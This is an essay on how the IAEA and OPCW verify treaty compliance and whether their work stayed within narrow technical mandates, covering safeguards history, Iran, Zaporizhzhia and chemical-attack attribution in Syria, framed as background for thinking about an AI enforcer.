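# Verification bodies with narrow technical mandates, and whether an AI enforcer could be held to one

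## What do verification bodies do, and what makes a mandate narrow?

A verification body is an international organisation that checks whether states are keeping their treaty commitments. The two best known are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors do the equivalent for chemical weapons. Verification here means checking compliance by agreed methods, whereas enforcement means penalising a violator or forcing it to comply.

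Institutions that hold power over others are often accused of expanding it. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues give examples in *Delegation under anarchy*, the opening chapter of a book on why states delegate tasks to international organisations. Protesters see the World Trade Organization as a runaway bureaucracy, and critics of the European Union see officials and judges gaining power beyond voters' control. The IAEA and the OPCW have roughly the opposite reputation, as technical bodies that kept to their measurements. People who think about AI systems that might one day enforce rules want to know whether the two bodies deserve that reputation and, if so, what produced it. Answering these questions requires a clear idea of what makes a mandate narrow. A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a treaty or its governing bodies give an organisation.

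### What the inspectors inspect

The IAEA is the older of the two. Its Statute took effect in 1957 and gave it two jobs, to spread the peaceful use of nuclear technology and to run safeguards, which are measures for verifying that nuclear material does not go to weapons. Safeguards expanded greatly after 1970, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force and obliged its members without nuclear weapons to accept them on all their nuclear material. The work is mainly a kind of audit. A state declares what material it holds and how that material moves, and about 270 inspectors compare its records with their own measurements, backed by cameras, seals and environmental samples. They also have to consider whether the state has left anything out. The IAEA sets its detection goals in terms of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody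 might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*, the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of unirradiated plutonium within a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

The OPCW verifies compliance with a single treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. For years the inspectors' main task was to watch that destruction. Findlay (2020), in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, describes this task as largely complete, with the emphasis moving to the chemical industry. Trapp (2019), a chemist who spent 13 years in senior posts at the OPCW,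 explains in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that auditing works less well in chemical plants, where inspectors have to rely on something closer to risk assessment and spot checks than to strict accounts. Inspectors examine equipment, read records, interview people and take samples, which they send under coded labels to accredited laboratories. They can also carry out a challenge inspection when one member suspects another of cheating, and investigate reports of chemical weapons use.

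### The same three organs

The IAEA and the OPCW have the same structure. All members meet in a conference, usually once a year. Between conferences, a smaller group of member states runs the organization. At the IAEA this is the Board of Governors, with 35 seats, and at the OPCW it is the Executive Council, with 41. Below them, a Director-General leads the secretariat, the permanent staff that includes the inspectors.

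The conference is formally the highest body, but Findlay argues that the smaller body matters most in practice, because it sets broad policy and handles cases of suspected cheating. The founders also made sure that the states with most at stake would have places on it. Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology to serve on the next one. Each region's members on the OPCW's Council must, as a rule, include the countries with the region's largest chemical industries.

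Member states supervise the secretariats closely, but they are supposed to do so only as a group. The IAEA Statute makes the Director General "subject to the control of the Board of Governors", and the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII The Organization* puts the OPCW's staff under the Executive Council's supervision. Both texts also say that staff numbers should be kept to a minimum. No single government may give orders to an inspector. Staff answer to the organisation, and members promise not to pressure them.

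### A ladder of powers

The powers a verification body might have can be ranked from harmless to dangerous, as judged by a state that fears an inspector with too much power. The table shows which bodies are at each level.

| Power | Example | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect data | An inspector takes a sample or reads a camera | Secretariat | Technical Secretariat |
| Find a discrepancy | A plant's books show more plutonium than inspectors can measure | Secretariat | Technical Secretariat |
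| Declare non-compliance | The IAEA Board's finding against Syria in 2011 | Board of Governors | Executive Council, though the treaty text is vague |
| Name the culprit | Identifying who released chlorine over a town | Seldom a separate step | Technical Secretariat, for Syria, since a decision of the members in 2018 |
| Punish | Suspending a member's rights | Board and General Conference | Conference, usually on the Council's recommendation |

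Staff handle the early stages, and the procedure is fairly mechanical. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute by Olli Heinonen, the former head of IAEA safeguards, describes the IAEA's process. If a facility's records do not match what an inspector observed, or a camera has recorded an unexplained event, that counts as a discrepancy. If the discrepancy involves a significant quantity of material, it becomes a possible anomaly and goes to the Director General. In either case, the state first gets a chance to explain. At the OPCW, the Technical Secretariat also consults the state concerned, and must tell the Executive Council about any doubts it could not clear up.

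The OPCW and IAEA secretariats have similar roles, but the IAEA's can do somewhat more on its own initiative. Findlay points out that only a member state can formally bring a case of non-compliance before the OPCW's Council, while the IAEA's Director General may build the case against a state himself. The IAEA's secretariat can also seek a special inspection without going to the Board. The OPCW's must wait for a member state to request a challenge inspection, which the Council can then stop by a three-quarters majority.

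Technical work becomes political judgment when a body declares non-compliance, and neither founding text clearly separates the two. The IAEA's Statute makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance", but a few lines later it has the Board act on any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". In practice, the Board has made that finding, though the text could be read as leaving it to the inspectors. When inspectors uncovered Iran's undeclared nuclear work after 2002, the Director General of the time declined to call it non-compliance and left that judgment to the Board. According to a scathing analysis from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, governments hoping for a negotiated settlement took until the end of 2005 to reach a conclusion that had been obvious for over three years.

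The Chemical Weapons Convention is even vaguer about who judges compliance. Trapp reports that some of its negotiators thought each state should judge for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to do it. He infers that the Council has the power, partly from its voting rules. The full Conference must first seek consensus on matters of substance, whereas the Council decides by a two-thirds vote of its members (28 of 41), which makes sense if the drafters wanted the Council to be able to reach a verdict over objections.

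Attribution, or naming the culprit, is hardly a separate question for the IAEA, because a safeguards agreement binds one state and that state is responsible for any breach. In a civil war, however, laboratory work may prove that somebody used sarin in an attack without showing who did. The OPCW's power to identify the attacker is recent and disputed.

Even the strongest sanctions available to the two organisations are weak. The IAEA's Board can cut off technical assistance and ask for the return of materials, and its General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's privileges by a two-thirds vote. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's Conference can restrict a member's rights or recommend collective measures, which other states can ignore. Neither body seems able to expel a member, although Findlay lists expulsion as a possible sanction. Article VIII of the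 Convention forbids depriving a state of its membership, and the IAEA's Statute provides for suspension but not expulsion. Anything heavier must come from the UN Security Council, where five permanent members hold a veto. Findlay's explanation is that governments will not specify punishments in advance because they might face those punishments themselves.

Secretariats have some power, because a Board cannot judge a discrepancy that nobody reported to it. According to Findlay, their influence is greatest, and most hazardous, when they decide what evidence of non-compliance to use and when to use it.

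### Narrow in what respect?

People may call a mandate narrow because it limits the subjects a body may examine, the type of finding it may make, or its power to act on what it finds. The ladder covers findings and action but not subject matter, which is independent of both. For example, a parking warden deals with a very narrow subject but can fine people on the spot, while a parliamentary committee might be able to investigate nearly anything without having the power to punish anyone.

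By subject matter, the IAEA as a whole is not narrow. Its staff write nuclear safety standards, help countries treat cancer and improve crops, and advise on protecting material from terrorists. Verification took about 39 percent of its 2020 budget, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Only its verification work, known as safeguards, could be called a narrow technical mandate. The OPCW's subject is narrower, though less so than it looks. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, including chemicals that nobody has yet made. Routine inspection covers only facilities connected with three lists of chemicals. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that negotiators chose these chemicals for their toxicity, their history as weapons and their commercial use. Because the ban is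 much wider than the inspection list, there is a good deal of room for argument about where the OPCW's mandate ends.

Both bodies have their strongest claim to being narrow in the type of finding they make. Trapp describes the inspectors' job as translation. Whether a state has broken a treaty is a legal and political question, and the staff must turn it into technical questions that bear directly on it, that accepted scientific methods can answer, and whose answers are meaningful to the diplomats. One such question would be whether a sample contained a breakdown product of sarin. The limits can be quite specific. The International Peace Institute (2017) noted that OPCW teams gathered evidence that someone had violated the Convention, but did not collect the additional evidence needed to establish a war crime.

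The IAEA has a similar limit, though people disagree about whether it is real. Formally, the agency judges only whether a state has kept its safeguards agreement. UNIDIR's study stresses that the agency has no authority to rule on whether the state has kept all its obligations under the NPT. Findlay regards this distinction as casuistry when a state has breached an agreement that exists only because of the treaty. He has a point about the politics, since nobody treats a finding of safeguards non-compliance as a minor technical matter. But the formal limit still keeps the IAEA from judging whether states have kept the NPT's promises on disarmament and sharing technology.

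On power to act, both mandates are narrow by any standard.

### Mission creep and authorised expansion

An organisation's work can grow in two ways. In authorised expansion, a treaty, a protocol or a vote of the members enlarges the mandate. Mission creep occurs when the work grows beyond the mandate without a clear decision by the members to enlarge it. Evidence that a body does more than it used to is therefore not enough to show mission creep.

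Some ways of authorising a change also require more consent than others. Amending the IAEA's Statute takes a two-thirds vote of the General Conference and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. The change then applies to every member, though a state that finds it unacceptable may leave. A protocol binds only the states that sign it. The Additional Protocol of 1997, for example, gives IAEA inspectors more information and access in those states. A majority vote is quicker than either method, but the outvoted states may continue to call the result mandate creep.

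An invented case shows where the distinction gets difficult. Suppose a chemical inspectorate buys a portable analyser because it can detect smaller traces of banned agents. The device also happens to detect illegal discharges of ordinary pollutants. Inspectors begin to record these, and the secretariat adds a pollution annex to its annual report. The council takes note of the report every year without discussing the annex, and the conference approves a budget with a line for more analysers. Five years later, one government cites the annex against another in a trade dispute.

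Buying the analyser was neither creep nor expansion. It gave the inspectors a better tool for the same task, and the Chemical Weapons Convention expressly requires the OPCW to consider using advances in science and technology. The annex is mission creep on the definition above, because it covers a new subject that the conference has not voted to delegate. Its defenders would point to the budget votes and the five years of silence, and international law does give weight to how the parties to a treaty behave afterwards, where their behaviour shows agreement. But approving money for equipment does not determine what the equipment may be used for, and no government ever had the chance to vote against pollution monitoring itself. If the conference voted to delegate the task, the annex would no longer be mission creep.

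A mandate could also widen gradually in the other two dimensions. Inspectors who report that a bomb contained sarin might begin to report whose aircraft dropped it. Or the secretariat might start publishing a list of unreliable states, knowing that banks will refuse to deal with them, which would give it a power to punish that no treaty mentions.

### Principals and agents

Social scientists usually describe who is supposed to prevent this in terms of principals and agents. A homeowner who hires a builder is a principal, and the builder is her agent. She gives him authority to act for her, on conditions, and can take it back. Hawkins and colleagues describe delegation to international organisations the same way, with member states as principals and the organisation as agent. They insist that a principal must be able both to grant authority and to revoke it.

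Agents do not always do what principals want. The builder may work slowly, which the theory calls shirking, or build the kitchen he prefers, which it calls slippage. Mission creep is mostly a form of slippage. Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish discretion, the leeway a principal deliberately grants, from autonomy, the room for independent action an agent has once all controls are in place. In their example, UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion because they could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but they had little autonomy because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results.

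The homeowner comparison fails in one important respect, because a verification body inspects its own principals. The state under suspicion pays dues, has a vote in the conference, and may hold a seat on the board that decides its case. It and its accuser will disagree about what the agent should be doing, and therefore about what counts as slippage. On the IAEA's Board, India, Pakistan and Israel can help judge whether an NPT member has kept its safeguards agreement, even though they have never joined the NPT themselves.

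Shirking matters as much as overreach, though people who worry about runaway institutions give it less attention. A secretariat could ignore awkward evidence without exceeding its mandate, and might even gain a reputation for restraint. Findlay does not want these organisations to pursue influence without limit, since they could exceed their mandates and intrude on their members' sovereignty. But he also holds that they are obliged to carry out their mandates as effectively and creatively as they can. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the material that states had declared, and they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme.

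## Has the IAEA stayed within its safeguards mandate?

In 1961 IAEA inspectors had rules for checking small reactors. Today the secretariat issues a yearly conclusion about the nuclear activities of almost every country. Whether the agency has stayed within its mandate depends on whether its members decided to expand safeguards in this way. The table lists the main steps, and its last column shows whether the inspected country also had to sign.

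| Step | What inspectors could newly do | Who approved it | Did the inspected state sign anything new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/66 agreements, 1960s | Check specified reactors, plants and fuel | Board of Governors | Yes |
| INFCIRC/153 agreements, from the early 1970s | Apply safeguards to all of a country's peaceful nuclear material | Board | Yes |
| Decisions after Iraq, 1991–1993 | Ask whether a country had declared everything | Board and General Conference | No |
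| Programme 93+2, Part 1, 1995 | Use more information and evaluate a country as a whole | Board | No |
| Model Additional Protocol, 1997 | Routinely visit places with no declared nuclear material | Board | Yes |
| Integrated safeguards, 2002 | Tailor inspections to countries that had earned a clean conclusion | Board "took note" and asked the Director General to proceed | No, but only countries with an Additional Protocol qualified |
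| State-level approaches for everyone, 2013–2014 | Tailor inspections to any country | Board "took note" | No |

### From single reactors to whole countries

The earliest agreements covered specific items. A country that bought a reactor accepted inspection of that reactor and its fuel, usually because the seller insisted. Noah Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (2020) traces how the Board extended the rules from small reactors to large ones in 1964. By 1968 it had approved a redesigned system that also covered plants for reprocessing spent fuel and making new fuel. This system is known by its document number, INFCIRC/66 (INFCIRC stands for "information circular"). The IAEA's text bases the system on Article III.A.5 of the Statute, which authorises the agency to administer safeguards. An inspector working under such an agreement had no mandate to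 ask about a neighbouring reactor that the agreement did not cover. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this type.

The NPT required broader safeguards. A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, in 1970 and 1971. Each NPT member without nuclear weapons concludes its own version, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under paragraph 2 of the model, the agency has a "right and obligation" to see that safeguards cover "all source or special fissionable material" that the state uses for peaceful purposes. It must do so in accordance with the terms of the agreement and for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that the material does not go to nuclear explosives. Paragraph 28 sets the technical aim, which *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of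 nuclear material". An IAEA guide, citing the same paragraph, adds that the risk of early detection should also deter governments from diverting material.

Paragraph 2 covers all material, but the detailed procedures mostly concern material a state has declared. For two decades inspectors followed the procedures. The first annual report, for 1976, concluded that none of the 40 states inspected had diverted a significant quantity of safeguarded material. According to Mayhew, the wording of this conclusion barely changed between 1979 and 1990.

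After the Gulf War of 1991, a UN Security Council resolution gave inspectors far more access than Iraq's safeguards agreement had. They found a secret programme that had tried several methods of enriching uranium, including electromagnetic separation and gas centrifuges, and had separated small amounts of plutonium. Mayhew cites one estimate that Iraq would have had its first weapon in autumn 1993. The problem in Iraq was not that the IAEA had exceeded its mandate, and the agency conceded in its statement for 1991 that a state could break its agreement without the agency noticing, particularly at undeclared sites.

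The members reacted quickly. In September 1991 the Board and the General Conference asked the Director General to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory, meaning that the country had described its declared material accurately and left nothing out. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that comprehensive agreements cover all material in peaceful use. A year later it demanded the same check in North Korea, which led to a standoff over a special inspection.

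The secretariat then spent two years on a package of reforms, Programme 93+2, and sorted its proposals by legal basis. Part 1 contained measures that the secretariat believed existing agreements already allowed, such as wider use of information and better technology. Laura Rockwood, who worked in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 until 2013, argues in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the biggest change in Part 1 was in evaluation, because analysts began to look at a country's nuclear programme as a connected whole instead of judging each facility separately. The Board let Part 1 go ahead in June 1995.

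Part 2 needed new consent, so it became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997 and each country may accept or decline. Where it is in force, inspectors get information about the whole fuel cycle. They can enter any building on a nuclear site, as well as factories that make parts for enrichment plants.

This is a very clear case of authorised expansion. The secretariat told the Board which measures it thought it could already take, and left each government to sign up to the more intrusive ones or refuse. But the secretariat also decided where to draw the line between the two groups, and critics later said it had drawn it in the wrong place.

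### The state-level concept

Before the reforms, inspectors worked from the Safeguards Criteria, which listed what to do at each type of facility. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) concedes that the Criteria left out the objectives these activities served, so inspectors concentrated on completing the list. They could complete it at a reactor without anybody asking how that particular country would go about making a bomb.

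The state-level concept plans safeguards around the country as a whole. For a state with a comprehensive agreement, the secretariat has to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Analysts then carry out acquisition path analysis, working out the technically plausible routes by which the country could acquire material for a weapon, given its facilities and know-how. They set an objective for detecting each step of each route, choose inspection measures to meet those objectives, and adjust for circumstances in the country. They record the result as a "state-level approach", which inspectors carry out through an annual plan. A group of specialists compares everything the agency knows about the country with what the country has declared, and the secretariat draws a conclusion every year.

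This can save a lot of work. In Rockwood's example, inspectors who are confident that a country has no hidden reprocessing plant can visit a power reactor once a year instead of four times. The secretariat needed to save work because, in the five years to 2014, the amount of material under safeguards grew by 14 percent and the number of facilities and other locations rose by 136, without a matching increase in resources.

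The record of member states' consent to tailored safeguards is patchier than for the Additional Protocol. The secretariat began to apply a tailored approach in Australia in 2001. The Board received the framework for this "integrated safeguards" system only in March 2002, when it took note of the document and asked the Director General to continue. Six months later the General Conference told him to make it a priority. The system covered countries that had an Additional Protocol and had received the "broader conclusion", meaning that the secretariat had seen no sign of diversion or of anything undeclared. The secretariat itself planned the extension to every country. The General Conference had encouraged state-level approaches in resolutions since 2006, but the Board only took note of the Director General's report explaining the extension.

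Two specialists close to the IAEA disagree about what it means for the Board to "take note" of something, which is the most common way members appear to assent. Mayhew writes that members usually understand it as approval. Rockwood calls it neutral, an acknowledgment that the Board has received information. A test for mission creep that looks for a clear decision by the members will therefore sometimes have no clear answer.

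Russia led the criticism at the Board's June 2012 meeting. It accused the secretariat of following General Conference resolutions selectively and of deciding on safeguards approaches "behind closed doors". Other governments shared some of these worries. They feared that a system that treated countries differently would let officials make political judgments about them, and that the secretariat would rely on intelligence from hostile governments. Some suspected that the system would let inspectors use Additional Protocol measures in countries that had never accepted the protocol. They also asked why the Board had not had the chance to approve any part of the system.

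Mayhew interviewed former officials and diplomats and found several reasons why the dispute arose eight years after the term first appeared in an IAEA report. In 2010 the head of safeguards, Herman Nackaerts, gave a speech that made an existing practice sound new. The Board's 2011 finding against Syria relied heavily on American intelligence, which unsettled some members. Then the annual report that reached the Board in June 2012 described internal procedures the Board had not seen before. Rockwood found Russia's role surprising because Russia had supported the earlier reforms and, since it has nuclear weapons, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement.

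Director General Yukiya Amano answered with an 11-page report in August 2013, which went down badly. The secretariat then held six technical meetings with member states and in August 2014 produced the much longer supplement. It gave these assurances, several of them repeated from 2013:

- The concept creates no new rights or obligations and does not reinterpret existing ones. The agency will not use it to obtain Additional Protocol access from a country without a protocol.
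- Path analysis is a technical exercise, with no judgment about whether a government intends to follow any path.
- Officials may take account of only six factors specific to a country: its type of agreement and the conclusion drawn about it, its fuel cycle and technical capabilities, the quality of its own accounting system, which measures the agency can practically use there, its cooperation, and the agency's past experience with it.
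- Counting nuclear material remains at the core of the system, and the overwhelming majority of information will still come from states themselves and from the agency's own inspections.
- The secretariat will consult each country about its approach, particularly about measures on its territory.

These are the secretariat's promises about its own behaviour, and some are open to interpretation. An official could easily find an unfriendly government less cooperative than a friendly one, and a country never sees the internal document that sets out the secretariat's approach to it. Still, the dispute constrained the secretariat, because governments can hold officials to a closed list of six factors, which none could do before 2012. Mayhew reports that even some vocal critics received the second document well. By the end of 2019 the secretariat had written approaches for 131 countries.

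### Correct, or complete as well?

The quarrel reopened a more basic one over whether the agency may check that a country's declaration is complete when the country has signed a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol. Rockwood argued in 2014 that the agency has both the right and the duty to do so. Daniel Joyner, an international lawyer, answered in Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* that she was revising the treaty after the fact. Both had in mind Iran, which had no protocol in force.

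Rockwood starts from the word "all" in paragraph 2. If safeguards must apply to all material in peaceful use, the agency has to find out whether it has been told about all of it. Joyner points to the phrase "in accordance with the terms of this Agreement" in the same sentence. International law requires treaty clauses to be read in context, and the context is a long set of procedures for checking declared material. The exception is the special inspection, in paragraphs 73 and 77, which the agency can seek when it considers a country's information inadequate. Joyner thinks the agency's tools define its authority, because it would make no sense for the drafters to impose a duty and supply the means for only half of it.

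The drafting record helps Rockwood's case. The negotiators rejected one government's proposal that inspection "shall be concerned solely with the material reported upon by the state concerned". Joyner's reply does not address this. He relies on later accounts of how people understood the system before 1991, including David Fischer's official history and the memoirs of Mohamed ElBaradei, a former Director General. Both describe inspectors who checked what states had declared. But Fischer limits his description to routine inspections, and ElBaradei writes that the agency could in theory have used special inspections to look for undeclared material. The agency seems to have had this authority but hardly used it. Before 1992, it had formally invoked special inspections only three times, always at declared locations.

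Rockwood also relies on the decisions about South Africa and North Korea, and on the Board's statement of February 1992. Some governments had objected that these concerned particular countries or took the form of a chairman's summary. She replies that all comprehensive agreements are the same in substance, and that the Board has used chairman's summaries even for findings of non-compliance. Joyner makes the more fundamental objection that each agreement is a treaty between the IAEA and one state, and the governing body of one party cannot settle what the treaty means. He cites the International Court of Justice's 2014 whaling judgment, in which the Court declined to treat resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as agreed interpretation when Japan had not supported them. Joyner is right that the Board's decisions do not bind Iran, though they are good evidence of what governments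 on the Board believed.

Rockwood says that comprehensive agreements already gave the agency authority to look for hidden material but few tools for doing so, and that the Additional Protocol was needed to make access broader and more routine. Joyner thinks her reading would make the protocol worse than useless, because the protocol limits inspectors' visits, while the older agreements as she reads them would let inspectors go anywhere, as often as they liked. Neither Rockwood nor the agency claims that much. Joyner himself accepts the procedure that the IAEA's 2014 report describes for a country without a protocol, in which the agency uses the measures in the agreement, evaluates the available information, asks the country for explanations and, if these are inadequate, seeks a special inspection under paragraphs 73 and 77.

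The two are closer than they sound. They still differ partly over whether the agency may look for signs of hidden material or must wait until some turn up. Rockwood has little patience with the second view, and repeats a joke that Director General Hans Blix made in 1995 about a man who searches for his key under the street lamp because the light is better there. Valery Bytchkov, one of the experts Mayhew interviewed, takes a position in between. He says the first part of the model agreement contains the authority to look at a whole country, but the procedures in the second part are built around facilities, which is why the Additional Protocol became necessary. The agency's practice fits this fairly well, since it draws the broader conclusion only for countries with a protocol.

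Rockwood has the stronger case on the text and the drafting history. But who is right matters surprisingly little for mission creep, because on neither view did the secretariat expand the mandate without the Board's approval. If Rockwood is right, the mandate always included checking that declarations were complete, and inspectors had neglected it. If Joyner is right, the mandate grew without the consent of the inspected countries, but governments on the Board voted for that growth.

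### Detonators in Iran

The inquiry into Iran's possible weapons work tested more directly which subjects the IAEA may investigate. Iran's agreement repeats paragraph 2 of the model almost word for word, including the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that nuclear material does not go to weapons, but much of what inspectors asked about involved no nuclear material. In November 2011 the IAEA presented evidence, some of it from more than ten governments, of work on detonators, high-explosive tests, computer models of a nuclear explosion and fitting a warhead to a missile.

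One can defend questions about warhead design as ordinary safeguards. A country that designs a warhead presumably expects to have nuclear material to put in it, so the design work is a reason to suspect undeclared material. But this argument would also justify looking into missile factories anywhere, and the agency has not claimed that authority. Its 2014 report describes path analysis as "focused on nuclear material (not on weaponization)", even though the Iran inquiry was still open. Mayhew quotes another description, in which the paths continued to "subsequent weaponization".

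Governments made Iran a special case. In 2005 the Board urged Iran to allow access to people, documents and military workshops, and acknowledged that this went beyond the formal requirements of Iran's safeguards agreement. In 2010 the Security Council required Iran to cooperate on questions about possible military dimensions. In July 2015 Iran and the agency agreed on a timetable for settling those questions.

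That December the secretariat reported that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It assessed that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. It found no credible indications of such work after 2009, or of any diversion of nuclear material in connection with it. The inquiry had gone beyond the normal subject of safeguards, but on the instructions of bodies entitled to give them. The Board, one of those bodies, then closed the inquiry.

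### Observers at Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, Europe's largest nuclear power station, in early 2022, and IAEA staff have been stationed there since that September. By November 2026 the agency was due to send its 37th team. Most of their work concerns nuclear safety, such as checking backup generators and inspecting damage. Safety is among the agency's tasks under its Statute but is separate from safeguards. Ukraine asked for the agency's help, and the Board has passed resolutions supporting the mission.

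Some of the work looks more like diplomacy. Director General Rafael Grossi drew up principles for protecting the plant, including that nobody should attack it or launch attacks from it. In late November 2026, according to Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026), the agency was negotiating a ninth local ceasefire so that crews could repair a power line. The plant had just switched to its diesel generators for the 28th time in the war. The IAEA's founders probably did not imagine its staff arranging truces, but each truce needs the agreement of both armies, which is a stricter form of consent than a Board vote.

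Russia wants the IAEA to go further and name those who attack the Zaporozhye nuclear plant. Alexey Likhachev, head of the state nuclear company Rosatom, made the demand at the General Conference on 14 September 2026. According to *Ukrainian army escalates tensions around Zaporozhye nuclear plant*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, he complained that the IAEA does little more than record the strikes and express concern. He wanted it to "clearly point to those responsible", and made it plain that he meant Ukraine.

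The IAEA's practice is to report and condemn an attack without naming the attacker. When the management of the Zaporizhzhia plant reported a drone strike on a turbine hall in May 2026, Grossi called striking nuclear facilities "extremely dangerous and irresponsible", according to the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET in *Grossi demands that IAEA mission be allowed into ZNPP facility*. His team asked to see the damage. Inside the hall they found fragments, a damaged metal hatch and the remains of burnt optical fibre, as Mondo's *IAEA: Nivoi zračenja u nuklearnoj elektrani Zaporožje su normalni* reports. Russia blamed a Ukrainian drone guided by optical fibre, and Ukraine's armed forces replied that they had no such drone with that range. Although the debris was directly relevant to this dispute, the statements attributed to Grossi did not take a side. Two months later he condemned the reported killing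 of the plant's chief engineer as "an unacceptable attack on the plant and its management", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026).

On 18 November 2026, Grossi explained to reporters why the agency does not assign blame for attacks on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. TASS's *Grossi says not IAEA's job to assign blame for attacks on ZNPP* presents him as saying that the agency has no authority to do so, but the words it quotes are about evidence. "We are an international corps of monitors," he said, and when monitors pronounce on something they must have "an independent capacity to verify" it. He also mentioned political considerations. In October he had stressed impartiality, according to RuNews24's *Гросси объяснил, почему МАГАТЭ не называет виновных в атаках на ЗАЭС* (2026). If the obstacle is evidence, better evidence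 would remove it, but impartiality is a reason not to assign blame even when inspectors know who is responsible.

The member states on the Board are less reticent. In March 2022 they passed a resolution deploring Russia's actions in Ukraine, including its seizure of nuclear facilities. A government's view of how broad a mandate should be can depend a good deal on whom the next finding is likely to embarrass. Russia complained in 2012 that the secretariat might make political judgments about states, but by 2026 it was demanding such a judgment.

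### How narrow is it now?

Safeguards cover much more than they did in the 1960s, and nearly all of the growth was authorised. Countries agreed to the two largest expansions, the comprehensive agreements and the Additional Protocol. The Iran inquiry went beyond these under special instructions. The IAEA's work at Zaporizhzhia falls mostly outside safeguards, so it is an example of an agency with a broad remit taking on new work under its safety mandate, and is little evidence of whether inspectors stayed within the safeguards mandate.

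The strongest argument that mission creep has occurred is that the IAEA now makes a different kind of finding. Inspectors used to report that declared nuclear material was accounted for. For countries with an Additional Protocol, the secretariat now also reports whether it has found any sign of undeclared nuclear activity anywhere in the country. Reaching that conclusion for the first time usually takes four to ten years and involves far more judgment than an audit. Governments asked for this kind of finding after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, but the secretariat developed much of the method itself and sometimes consulted them late. It has not judged governments' intentions, and it has declined to say who attacked the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

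The secretariat's power to act has hardly changed. None of these steps let an inspector punish anyone. The closest thing to a penalty is losing the broader conclusion, because a country can expect fewer inspections while it has the conclusion and more if it loses it. When Mayhew wrote in 2020, only Libya had lost it.

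## Has the OPCW stayed within its verification mandate?

OPCW staff were identifying the air force that had dropped chlorine on Syrian towns while the IAEA's Director General was declining to say who had attacked a power station. The OPCW's members gave staff the job of identifying attackers at a special session in June 2018. Russia, China, India and 21 other countries objected that the treaty gave the OPCW no such role. If they were right, the members had no power to add it, however many voted for it.

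### Declared weapons and undeclared ones

For about its first 15 years, the OPCW mostly did the work its founders had planned, checking declared weapons and watching their destruction. The United States finished destroying the last of the large declared stockpiles in 2023. Inspections of chemical plants continue. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* in November 2026, Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero welcomed a budget that brings the number of these inspections back up to 241 in 2027, after a funding gap.

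The OPCW stayed within its mandate when it investigated Syria's chemical weapons declaration, because checking declarations is its central task. Syria joined the Convention in September 2013 under threat of Western air strikes, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Inspectors doubted that the declaration was complete. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, they have raised 26 problems with it since 2014 and resolved only seven. In May 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government had opened the country to them, they found dozens of bombs and rockets that Syria had never declared.

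### Whether, but not who

Reports of new gas attacks were harder to fit into the mandate. The Convention has a procedure for investigating alleged use, but a member state has to request an investigation, and none did over Syria. In 2014 the Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, set up a Fact-Finding Mission anyway, relying on a general responsibility to uphold the treaty's purpose and on Syria's consent. The mission's later reports, such as OPCW (2022) on an attack in the town of Kafr Zeita, cite two Executive Council decisions of February and November 2015 as the basis for its work. So for most of its first year the mission ran largely on the Director-General's authority.

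This was the closest the secretariat came to mission creep, closer than anything it did in 2018. I would still say it improvised within its mandate, because the treaty plainly covers the use of chemical weapons, the inspected state agreed, and the Council soon backed the move.

The mission could decide only whether somebody had used a chemical weapon. Only the government and its allies flew helicopters in the war, so readers could sometimes guess who was responsible, but the inspectors did not name anyone.

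In August 2015 the UN Security Council, with Russia's support, created a second body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify "to the greatest extent feasible" the people, groups or governments behind attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed (OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2016). The Mechanism blamed Syria's armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, the Syrian state for the release of sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State for two attacks, at Marea and Um-Housh.

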